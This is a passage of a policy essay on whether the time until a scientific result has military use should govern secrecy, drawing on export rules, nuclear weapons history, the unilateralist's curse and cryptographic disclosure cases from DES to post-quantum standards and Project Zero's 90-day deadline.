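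The directive has outlasted the Soviet Union. Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, told the armed services in a 2010 memo not to restrict fundamental research results unless they were classified (FAS, 2010). The Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in guidance cleared for release in August 2025. According to COGR (2025), an association of research universities, the department presumes that research is fundamental if its basic research budget funds the work, or if its applied research budget funds the work and it takes place on a campus. The department can override the presumption where it needs controls.

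The 2026 rules keep the directive's definition but restrict whom American scientists may work with. The Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, bars its fundamental research money from collaborations with organisations on any of more than a dozen government lists. Reviewers check the past five years for funding, patents and affiliations that could require precautions. This is the only period in the decision table, and it covers a researcher's past, not a technology's future as the Corson Panel's "short" time did. Papers written with someone at a listed organisation can lead to precautions but are not enough to justify refusing a grant.

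Other agencies and universities are moving the same way. The National Science Foundation announced a similar ban in July 2026, effective in the fiscal year that began that October, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). In August the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign collaborations. One of the lists they had to check named 130 institutions and had just been expanded to include prominent civilian universities, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). By October some universities were cutting foreign ties, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*.

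Under these bans, an American scientist can still publish a result that a listed university can read the next day. The bans make more sense as protection for know-how, which was also the Corson Panel's main worry. But the panel would have limited foreign participation only in research that met its four criteria, while the new bans apply no matter how distant the military use is. Officials therefore don't have to predict when that use will come, which they admit they cannot do. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about when the security effects of some rapidly evolving technologies will appear.

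### Basic research and readiness as substitutes for time

Export controls are more lenient toward research that is far from application, but they don't set a number of years. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that the American exemption for fundamental research depends on an intention to publish freely. The exemption covers applied work as well as basic. A university group can therefore work on a better infrared sensor with foreign colleagues and remain exempt, even if an army could use the sensor within two years.

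The European Union's dual-use regulation uses a narrower test. It exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. It also exempts information already in the public domain. The infrared group's work has a practical aim, so it probably wouldn't qualify as basic research, and the group might need a licence to send controlled technical details abroad before publication.

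The European test comes closer to a rule based on the lag, because research without a practical aim usually takes longer to be put to use. But Hahn and Strassmann's work on uranium, which concerned fundamental principles, led to a weapon in under seven years. The American test depends on whether the researchers intend to publish, which doesn't indicate how long the lag will be.

Technology readiness levels offer a more detailed substitute. European guidance on export control encourages universities to use them when deciding whether a project still counts as basic research. The lowest levels fit the definition well, but a prototype working in realistic conditions does not. The scale is useful because a reviewer can check what a group has built but can only guess when the military might use it.

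But readiness measures how developed a technology is, and the remaining work can take months or decades. A readiness test would have rated Hülsmeyer's complete radio-echo device above Randall and Boot's first laboratory magnetron, and so restricted the device and not the magnetron. Yet radio echoes took 35 years to reach military use, while the magnetron took 15 months.

### Rules that limit how long secrecy lasts

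Some rules make a restriction expire unless it is renewed. An American patent secrecy order normally lasts up to a year. The government can renew it for another year, any number of times, if the responsible agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. Corson described an order from about 1978 against a researcher at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cryptographic invention. After a long silence, the researcher was told by postcard that the work was secret and not to discuss it with anyone.

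Yearly renewal has an important advantage over a rule based on the expected lag, because officials don't have to predict when a rival will use an invention. In 1978 an official had to judge only whether disclosure would do harm during the coming year, and could look again twelve months later with better information about foreign research and available defences. But an agency can renew an order out of habit, and the inventor is poorly placed to object because outside experts who might show that the secret is stale are not allowed to see it.

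Classified documents have longer deadlines. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. When they classify it, they must set a date or event for declassification. If they cannot identify an earlier one, the usual term is ten years, or up to 25 for sensitive information. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, for example for information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Data on the design of nuclear weapons fall under a separate law and have no automatic declassification date.

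These deadlines prevent secrecy from continuing merely because nobody has reviewed a file, but they have little to do with the lag. If defenders need only two years, a ten-year term keeps research secret for eight years longer than necessary. If no defence is expected, even 25 years may be too short, which helps to explain the exemption for weapons of mass destruction.

It can be better to end controls after a particular event than on a fixed date. Industrial leaders told the Corson Panel that controls should end promptly once a technology was no longer state of the art or other countries had it. American research on magnetic fusion, an attempt to get energy by joining light atomic nuclei, had already followed roughly that course. The government kept it secret until 1958, when scientists from Britain, India and the Soviet Union revealed their own results. Alexander recounts that the United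 States then declassified its work because it could no longer control the knowledge and had more to gain from collaboration.

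## Why might the lag be the right test, and why the wrong one?

Most of these rules do not require a forecast of the lag, largely because officials cannot make a reliable one. Even if they could, whether the lag should decide what researchers publish would depend on what withholding a result achieves. A simple model makes this easier to work out.

### Years without a defence

Let *T* be the number of years until a rival can use a result, and *D* the number of years until a defence against that use is in place. The exposure is the time when the rival can use the result and nobody can protect against it, which is *D* − *T* years, or zero if *D* − *T* is negative. The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates of any real case.

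| Case | Decision | *T* | *D* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Publish | 1 | 4 | 3 years |
| Near | Withhold, and warn defenders privately | 3 | 4 | 1 year |
| Distant | Publish | 30 | 15 | None |
| Distant | Withhold, and warn nobody | 35 | 45 | 10 years |

In the near case, withholding the paper slows the rival by two years. The defenders lose no time, because the researchers have told them privately, so the exposure falls from three years to one. Without that warning, the defenders would learn of the work only when the paper appeared two years later. Their defence would then be ready in year six, and the exposure would again be three years.

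In the distant case, the other parts of the weapon will take decades to appear. If the researchers publish, a defence will be ready fifteen years before anyone needs it. Suppose instead that they keep quiet and another group publishes the result in year 30. The other parts will exist by then, so a rival will need only five more years to build the weapon, while the defenders will still need fifteen to build a defence. Secrecy would therefore leave the defenders exposed for ten years, which publication would have prevented.

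The two cases differ in more than their lags, because only the near one includes a warning. With a private warning, the distant case would have no exposure either. But a distant danger often has no obvious defenders to warn. A software company can repair its own program next month, whereas in 1940 nobody could have said who should prepare for the military use of number theory. Researchers also neglect defenders when the danger is near. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, found that only eight took a concrete protective step, such as reporting a weakness or advising defenders. The papers that withheld code or prompts took no other protective step.

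The conclusions change if no defence is possible. In that case the danger never ends once it begins, and withholding publication can only postpone it. A two-year delay is worth the same whether the danger would have begun next year or in thirty years, unless one cares less about people who live later. The value of withholding therefore depends on how long it delays the danger, not on the lag between discovery and military use.

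Quick rediscovery also makes the lag irrelevant. If another group will publish the same result in three months, withholding it raises *T* in the near case from 1 year to 1.25 and reduces the exposure from 3 years to 2.75, so the short lag, though alarming, is almost no reason to withhold the result.

People already compare the time to a threat with the time to a defence. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner if their data must stay secret for a long time. An eavesdropper can record a message now and decrypt it later, so replacing the encryption only when the computer arrives would be too late for such data.

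Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses a similar idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability in the most advanced AI models and its spread to models that anyone can get. The cost of reproducing a given ability falls quickly, so Toner expects that attempts to restrict it indefinitely will fail. Short delays are still useful if people use them to build defences such as disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment. Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short, which in the model's terms means that *T* would be smaller than *D* whatever anyone did.

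### What a short lag has in its favour

The obvious argument for using the lag as a test is that, if defences usually take several years to build, results with short lags leave the longest period without a defence. A better argument is that withholding a result close to military use is more likely to delay the weapon than withholding one further from use.

A short lag is a sign that the other things a weapon needs are ready, so keeping the discovery secret could delay the weapon. Suppose a weapon needs both a new result and a certain kind of computer. If the computer already exists, keeping the result secret for five years could delay the weapon by five years. If the computer will not exist for thirty years, the same secrecy would not delay the weapon, because engineers would have to wait for the computer anyway.

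Secrets also tend not to last long enough to affect a distant weapon. If other groups have a 20% chance each year of finding the same result, a secret has a 64% chance of lasting two years but only about one chance in 800 of lasting thirty, the length assumed for the distant case in the table. A government that wanted to delay a distant weapon would have to keep the secret for decades, and civilian users would go without the result for as long.

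A lag test also limits what officials can restrict. Almost any result in physics or biology might help an army someday, so a rule that counted all possible uses would let a cautious official restrict most of science. If the rule requires military use to be near, the official has to name the use and explain why they expect it soon.

These arguments justify considering the lag, but not relying on it alone. A result with *T* = 1 and *D* = 0.5 leaves no exposure, while one with *T* = 10 and *D* = 25 leaves fifteen years of exposure. A rule that restricted everything with a lag under five years would restrict the harmless result and allow the dangerous one.

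Uncertainty makes the lag even less reliable as a test. Suppose experts think a result is equally likely to reach a rival in 5 years or in 55, and a defence takes 15 years to develop. The average lag is 30 years, which suggests the defence will be ready in time. But there is an even chance of 10 years without a defence, so the expected exposure is 5 years. An official who used the average would miss this exposure, because the average offsets the 10-year gap in one case with the 40 spare years in the other, even though those spare years do nothing to shorten the gap.

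A supporter of the lag test could use the earliest plausible date for military use instead of the average. That would have covered fission in early 1939, when most physicists thought a bomb was remote but some did not. It would also cover many results that never become weapons, so the test would lose much of the narrowness that made it attractive. Scientists would have to decide what counts as plausible, too. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) criticises a similar standard in American biology policy, under which researchers must judge whether one can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious. It objects that the government has left people who are not experts in oversight to apply vague and uncertain standards.

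### Severity, ease of use and who gains more

The severity of a possible attack can outweigh a difference of a few years in the lag. Expected harm is roughly the years of exposure times the yearly chance of an attack times the damage an attack would do. A result that leaves three years of exposure, with a 10% chance each year of an attack that kills 100 people, has an expected toll of 30 deaths. A result that leaves only one year of exposure, with a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million, has an expected toll of 10,000.

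But an editor can't decide whether to publish from severity alone. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, point out that greater potential harm increases both the risks and the benefits of disclosure. A flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website, so it is more important both to keep attackers from learning of it and to get it repaired. They propose comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

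On the attackers' side, they first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. They then consider whether attackers could understand and apply it, and how much else attackers would need. They describe a "Goldilocks zone" of ability where publication helps most, because attackers there can apply the result but could not have found it. A leading weapons laboratory may not need the paper, and a novice can't use it.

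This zone depends on what the researchers release. A deep insight that only a handful of people could have had is useful even to very capable groups, while ready-made code for breaking into a computer is useful to people with hardly any skill. An AI paper might contain a new idea, code and a trained model. The idea helps experts who had not thought of it, the code helps weaker programmers, and the model helps people who cannot afford to train one. Each part has its own *T* for each kind of rival, so a single lag for the whole paper is too coarse. Withholding one part may be enough.

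On the defenders' side, publication helps if it tells them something new, if more people then work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists that they can spread at a reasonable cost. The last condition explains much of the variation between fields:

- Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair out automatically.
- In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The remedy was to replace the master-key system, and someone would have had to do that building by building.
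- Some viruses resist vaccines. There is still no vaccine against HIV.
- A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but does not help anyone build a better bunker.

The software flaw has the shortest lag, since an attacker might use it the same day, yet it is often the best candidate for publication once the maker has had time to prepare a repair. The centrifuge design takes years to use but is a much worse candidate. A rule that restricted publication more tightly when the lag was shorter would therefore treat these two cases the wrong way round.

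Shevlane and Dafoe developed the comparison because AI researchers were borrowing arguments for openness from computer security. They suspected that AI misuse would be harder to repair. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop relying on voices to recognise each other. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases.

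They also disagree with the simple treatment of rediscovery. They accept that publication does less damage if an attacker would discover the result independently, but they reject the excuse that another researcher will publish soon anyway. If every group reasons like that, all of them publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did. They want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow. This is good advice when a field can coordinate, as American physicists did in 1940, but otherwise a group that withholds alone gives up its credit and barely slows the attacker, as the model predicts.

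### Imminence as one criterion among several

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, gave time a smaller role. In a 2012 book, *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, he and his contributors rated 14 emerging technologies in biology and chemistry as high, medium or low on four criteria for the risk of misuse:

1. how accessible the technology is
2. how easily someone could misuse it
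3. how much harm misuse could do
4. how imminent misuse is

They rated how easily governments and others could control each technology separately from its risk. The control rating depended on the technology's maturity, the number of scientific disciplines it combined, whether it was mainly equipment or information, how fast it was advancing, and how far it had spread internationally. Only chemical microprocessing devices, miniature reactors that control chemical production precisely, scored high on both risk and controllability, and Tucker and a co-author made them the first priority. Viral genome synthesis was one of five technologies in the next group.

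Imminence can raise or lower a technology's score in Tucker's scheme, but a distant technology could still deserve attention because misuse would be easy and catastrophic. The same technology would have escaped restriction under the Corson Panel's rule, which made a short time to application a necessary condition. However, Tucker wanted to decide which technologies needed some form of governance, which could be as mild as a professional code of conduct, while the panel wanted to limit when the government could restrict research. It makes sense to demand more evidence for a ban than for a code of conduct.

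Michael Moodie, who reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, noted that the ratings had to be subjective and wondered whether an equally expert group would have reached the same ones. He also questioned the assumption that somebody would want to misuse each technology. One of the book's case studies describes how the insecticide Amiton became the starting point for a family of nerve agents. People in government and industry had to work together to turn the civilian compound into a weapon, so the imminence of misuse depends partly on what people decide to do.

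### Restraint before the danger is clear

Moodie also complained that Tucker thought early assessments too uncertain to predict misuse, although early measures could have the greatest effect. The British scholar David Collingridge had described this problem in 1980, in a passage Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can control a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control is "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls this a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

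The dilemma is a serious objection to waiting until the lag is short. A military use is easier to recognise when it is near, but by then the important papers may have been public for years. Publication is also irreversible, unlike most of the decisions Collingridge had in mind. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI systems that quickly produce new knowledge could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible too.

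Collingridge's own remedies included keeping options open, preferring decisions that people can correct later, and continually searching for errors. Withholding a paper keeps options open, since researchers can still publish it next year, but waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose a paper has a 1% chance of leading to a harm of 1,000 units, so the expected harm is 10 units, and science loses 2 units for each year of delay. If a year of study has an even chance of revealing the danger in time, waiting prevents an expected harm of 5 units, which is more than the 2 units lost. If the use is so remote that a year of study has only a 2% chance of revealing it, waiting prevents an expected harm of 0.2 units, which is less than the loss.

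Most distant results are like the second example, which is the best argument against a general policy of early restraint. That argument fails when scientists can already see how a distant harm would come about, as they can with mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. If the harm would be catastrophic and no defence is expected, there is no reason under the model to wait until the lag is short. A short lag is therefore not always necessary for restraint.

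American biosecurity rules may also be too narrow. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises them for covering mainly pathogens and knowledge that someone could "directly" misapply. Slower routes to harm, such as combinations of biology and AI, fell outside them. Rules that included every indirect route would cover far too much research, but a government could monitor these combinations without restricting the papers.

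A decision to withhold material is also easier to correct if somebody has to review it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a named committee approve each restriction, set a date for reconsidering it, and record in a public log what kinds of material it has withheld. *Agentic Economies* favours structured access, sharing material to different degrees with different people instead of choosing between full release and secrecy. Both would have suited the near case in the table, where the benefit came from telling the right people. Applying them to every distant result would take a lot of resources, and a public log can reveal that a field contains material worth hiding.

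### What science loses, and what a paper cannot teach

One argument for openness is that scientists find mistakes faster when more of them can check a result. This was part of the Corson Panel's argument for "security by accomplishment". It applies to dangerous results too, because defenders who rely on a mistaken secret finding may prepare for the wrong threat.

Withholding a result also withholds its civilian uses. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave these out of their comparison, along with economic growth, international cooperation and public oversight of research. They warn that a publication that harms security on balance may still be worthwhile. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that limits on what AI systems can do block good uses as well as bad ones, can fail, and become harder to maintain as more groups learn to build the systems. It recommends that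 society also prepare to prevent dangerous uses, block attacks and repair the damage afterwards. For some results, then, *D* may depend more on hospitals and emergency plans than on anything in the paper that reports them. Withholding that paper would do little to slow these preparations, provided somebody had explained why they were needed.

Another argument for openness is that a lack of papers rarely holds weapon makers back. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die out and later engineers would partly have to reinvent them. The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

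The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and decades of test results, yet they still relied on judgment. One designer said that the programs accounted for at best 95% of the physics and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosive power came within 25% of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything designers knew into a secret textbook but failed because the knowledge kept changing.

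The history of the atomic bomb is consistent with this. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff was about 3,000, mostly because turning known physics into a working device raised so many practical problems. Soviet engineers had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, but still took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but its copy took five years, and the team filled gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape.

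Iraq's programme is the closest thing to a test of whether a country can make up for a lack of skilled people with published research and bought equipment. By 1991 the Iraqis had searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised furnaces, presses and cameras from Western companies. They had produced at least five designs but no bomb, and a shortage of skilled people held back both bomb design and uranium enrichment. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also slowed the programme, so the shortage does not explain the whole delay.

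MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge other weaknesses in their evidence. Some designers had an interest in stressing judgment, because the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests. The programmes had to make uranium-235 or plutonium as well as design a weapon, so nobody knows how long design alone would have taken. Most interviewees worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, and a crude one may need less skill. Countries that began later also knew that a bomb was possible, and could get some of the skills from civilian nuclear power.

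People often answer this whole argument with an American experiment from the 1960s. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified material, and they succeeded. But they produced only a design on paper. Dennis's partial list of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, includes bomb material, processing plants, chemists, electronics specialists, money, institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about the basic design gained little, but it does little to show that a reader of the same material could have built a bomb.

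*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested the role of skill in biology with a randomised trial, comparing novices who had help from AI language models with novices who did not, on tasks in a real laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the 153 participants worked on parts of a process for making viruses, and that AI help did not significantly improve their success, though it brought modest gains in intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show technique. The review also cites a later analysis, according to which such trials understate the risk and people exaggerate the barrier of tacit knowledge. The trial used models from mid-2025 and complete beginners, so it provides little evidence about what newer models could do for a trained biologist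 from a neighbouring field.

If skill is the bottleneck, publishing or withholding a paper barely changes *T*. That favours openness for most descriptions of difficult laboratory work or engineering. The argument does not cover a working computer exploit or a downloadable model, because its makers have already done the skilled work. Rivals also differ so much in skill that an official has to decide which of them the rule is meant to slow.

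### When any one scientist can publish

Even a good test can fail if many people apply it separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If each member acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic one decides for all. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

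If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In one of their examples, each person has about a 16% chance of making a mistake. With four people, the chance that at least one makes a mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

A rule based on the lag would have the same problem. Suppose laboratories may publish any result whose lag they estimate at more than ten years, and five of them hold a result whose true lag is eight. Each estimates the lag independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of five years. A single laboratory has a 34% chance of overestimating the lag enough to publish. The chance that at least one of the five will is 88%.

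Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their reasoning before acting, allow for the likelihood that they are the group's most optimistic member, or defer to a vote or an institution. If the five laboratories decided by majority vote, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 88% to about 23%.

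The curse also works in reverse, when any member can block an action. If the true lag were twelve years and each of five reviewers had a veto, the same errors would give an 88% chance that at least one reviewer wrongly blocked the paper. A system that gives many censors a veto is therefore likely to suppress too much, even if every censor is reasonable.

These figures hold only if the scientists' errors are independent. Scientists in one field read the same papers and often make the same mistake, and a vote does not correct a shared mistake. In early 1939, most nuclear physicists would probably have voted to keep publishing on fission.

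Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the historical objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this as evidence against conformity in general. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have been useful when scholars were too deferential, but that scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first, and this has weakened their deference.

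That answer is more convincing for catastrophic harms than for ordinary ones. A society benefits from tolerating mavericks who are usually right and whose mistakes are small, but a good average record is much less reassuring when one mistake could kill millions. The argument for conformity therefore depends on how severe a mistake could be, which a paper's lag does not indicate.

Trying to stop a lone publisher can make matters worse. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* prepared an article guessing at how the hydrogen bomb works, and the government sued to block it. MacKenzie recounts that the case drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A student working for a civil liberties group then found a detailed weapons report in the public library at Los Alamos, which officials had declassified by mistake.

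National rules can restrain scientists within a country, but the same problem remains between countries. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, the government that judges an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If one government allows publication only when the lag is at least twenty years and another requires only five, a result found by scientists in both countries will come out under the five-year rule.

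## How long have results in cryptography been held back?

An atomic bomb required enormous factories, but a mathematical method for breaking codes may require only a computer and some intercepted messages. An intelligence service with both can use the method within days, so the lag to first operational use can be close to zero. Cryptographers, who design codes and test them by trying to break them, have argued about secrecy since the 1970s. Some results stayed secret for decades and others for a few weeks. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that they were withholding discoveries about encryption in everyday use.

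### The NSA and the academics

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own. It had a near monopoly on American cryptography until the mid-1970s, when the government proposed the IBM-designed Data Encryption Standard (DES) for civilian use. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that the key was only 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys, few enough for a rich government to try them all. Critics suspected that the NSA had wanted a weak cipher. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, called this "totally false" in 1979. The cr.yp.to blog (2022) contrasts his denial with a later account of the agency's influence on the design, and calls that influence sabotage.

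In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published many of the new papers. He warned that giving such work to foreigners could violate arms export rules. The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own. Two of Hellman's students were due to speak at the institute's upcoming symposium in Ithaca, New York. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented the papers with the students standing beside him. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had offered readers of *Scientific American* a copy of their paper on encryption with primes, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology delayed the mailing for some months while its lawyers considered the risk. The magazine had already explained the method, so the delay kept little secret.

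The secrecy order against the Milwaukee researcher, George Davida, followed in 1978, and the government withdrew it after the university protested. Inman then tried to reach an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended voluntary prepublication review by the NSA. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

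The system had no power over anyone who declined to take part. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from Ithaca, but someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The NSA also had a conflict of interest as a reviewer, because a paper that helped American banks protect their messages could help foreign governments do the same. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency worked against securing private communications from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, although it sometimes helped. Civilian and military benefits are unusually hard to separate in cryptography, because a bank and an army can both use the same cipher as soon as someone writes the program.

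### Two secrets and their rediscovery

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote a secret report arguing that two people could exchange private messages without first agreeing on a key, but he had no mathematical way to do it. In November 1973 a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, heard about the problem and found essentially the same method, based on prime numbers, that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman discovered in 1977. GCHQ made the work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

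By 1974 the IBM team that designed the cipher DES knew of differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking ciphers of that type, and had strengthened DES against it. After talking to the NSA, the team kept both the method and the reasons for its design secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the method in 1990, at least 16 years after IBM learned of it. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, gave a full account of what the designers had known.

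| Result | Found in secret | Found openly by others | Years before rediscovery | Secret officially revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 | 1997 |
| Encryption with primes | 1973 | 1977 | About 3½ | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 | 1994 |

GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, but other mathematicians found and published it after about four, only about a year after Diffie and Hellman had shown them what to look for. For the remaining twenty years, the secrecy hid little more than the fact that Cocks had been first. GCHQ also seems to have made little use of the method while nobody else had it, partly because computers were slow.

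The IBM secret lasted much longer and had a clearer effect. DES already resisted differential cryptanalysis, so keeping the method secret did not protect its users, and designers elsewhere did not know what to guard against. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, proved very weak against the method. The NSA may have intended this, because it benefited from foreign ciphers it could break. The secrecy also fed suspicion of DES, because outsiders could not tell whether unexplained changes to the design had made it stronger or weaker.

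These two cases are probably not typical, because historians can only measure how long a result stayed secret once somebody has revealed it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. The NSA may have results from the 1980s that nobody outside the agency has found, and those would raise the average delay.

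### Shor's algorithm and a thirty-year warning

In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Such a machine could break the encryption that had given Hardy's number theory a military use, along with a related kind based on elliptic curves. Quantum computers use quantum particles or circuits called qubits instead of ordinary bits. As of December 2026, nobody is known to have built one that can run Shor's method on numbers of a useful size, so the lag to the first use against real messages is already 32 years.

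Cryptographers used the warning to look for mathematical problems that would be hard even for a quantum computer. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography’s Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here’s How It Will Work* (2022) explains the most successful candidate, lattices, which are regular patterns of points. Take the points (101, 19) and (235, 44). It is easy to find other points in the same lattice by adding or subtracting these two any number of times, but harder to find one close to (0, 0). One such point is (2, 1), which is seven times the first point minus three times the second. A computer can solve this puzzle at once in two dimensions, but no one knows a fast method for the hundreds of dimensions that real systems use, even with a quantum computer.

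The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, after what it describes as an eight-year effort. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most valuable systems to the new methods by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). If agencies meet those dates, the move will be complete about 37 years after Shor's paper.

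Defenders made little effort for most of that time. NIST did not ask for proposals until 2016, 22 years after the paper. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* quotes the cryptographer Daniel Gardham, who told the Associated Press that quantum computing researchers in the 1990s "really weren't sure we'd ever build one". The long lag gave defenders time to prepare, but it also made it easier to justify waiting. Publication still helped them greatly. If Shor's method had become known only five years before a suitable machine was built, an eight-year search for new standards would have ended three years after the machine arrived, and the standards would still have had to be installed.

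Stored messages shorten the warning, as Mosca pointed out, and the NSA says that adversaries already collect them to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If messages must stay secret for *S* years, the defence has to be ready *S* years earlier, so the exposure grows from *D* − *T* to

*D* + *S* − *T*

where *D* is again the time to defence and *T* the time until a rival can use the result. Suppose everyone replaces the old encryption by the end of 2030, 36 years after Shor's paper, and a quantum computer able to break it arrives at the end of 2034, after 40 years. The defence seems to be four years early. But if messages must stay secret for ten years, the exposure is 36 + 10 − 40 = 6 years. An eavesdropper who has saved the messages sent from the end of 2024 to the end of 2030 can read them while they are still sensitive.

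Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, mostly avoid this problem, because a forger must have the machine while people still trust the old signatures. *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* reports that the order sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for encryption keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. Signatures may have the later deadline for this reason.

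### Ninety days for software

The clearest time limit on secrecy applies to software flaws. In the 1990s and 2000s, some researchers wanted to publish every flaw immediately, so that users could protect themselves and companies would feel pressure to fix the flaws. Others wanted to publish nothing, because details help attackers. The usual compromise is to tell the software's maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish.

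Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, started in 2014 and made 90 days the best-known limit on keeping a flaw private. If the maker has not repaired the flaw by then, the team generally publishes it. Since 2021, when a maker has met the deadline, the team has usually waited 30 days after the repair to give users time to install it. If attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets seven days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days.

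The seven-day rule calls for less secrecy when harmful use is near, not more, because once attackers know about a flaw, keeping it secret mainly stops users from protecting themselves. The deadline also does not require anyone to forecast when an attack will come. It depends on how long a competent company needs to write a fix, and companies know much more about that than about their attackers' plans.

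This arrangement works poorly for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption, because no single company can repair it and the replacement may require new standards, new programs and sometimes new hardware. Ninety days is long enough to correct a line of code in a web browser, but agencies and companies are taking years to replace the encryption that quantum computers threaten. Researchers who found such weaknesses in 2026 therefore had no suitable deadline to follow, even though the custom of setting one had been tested.

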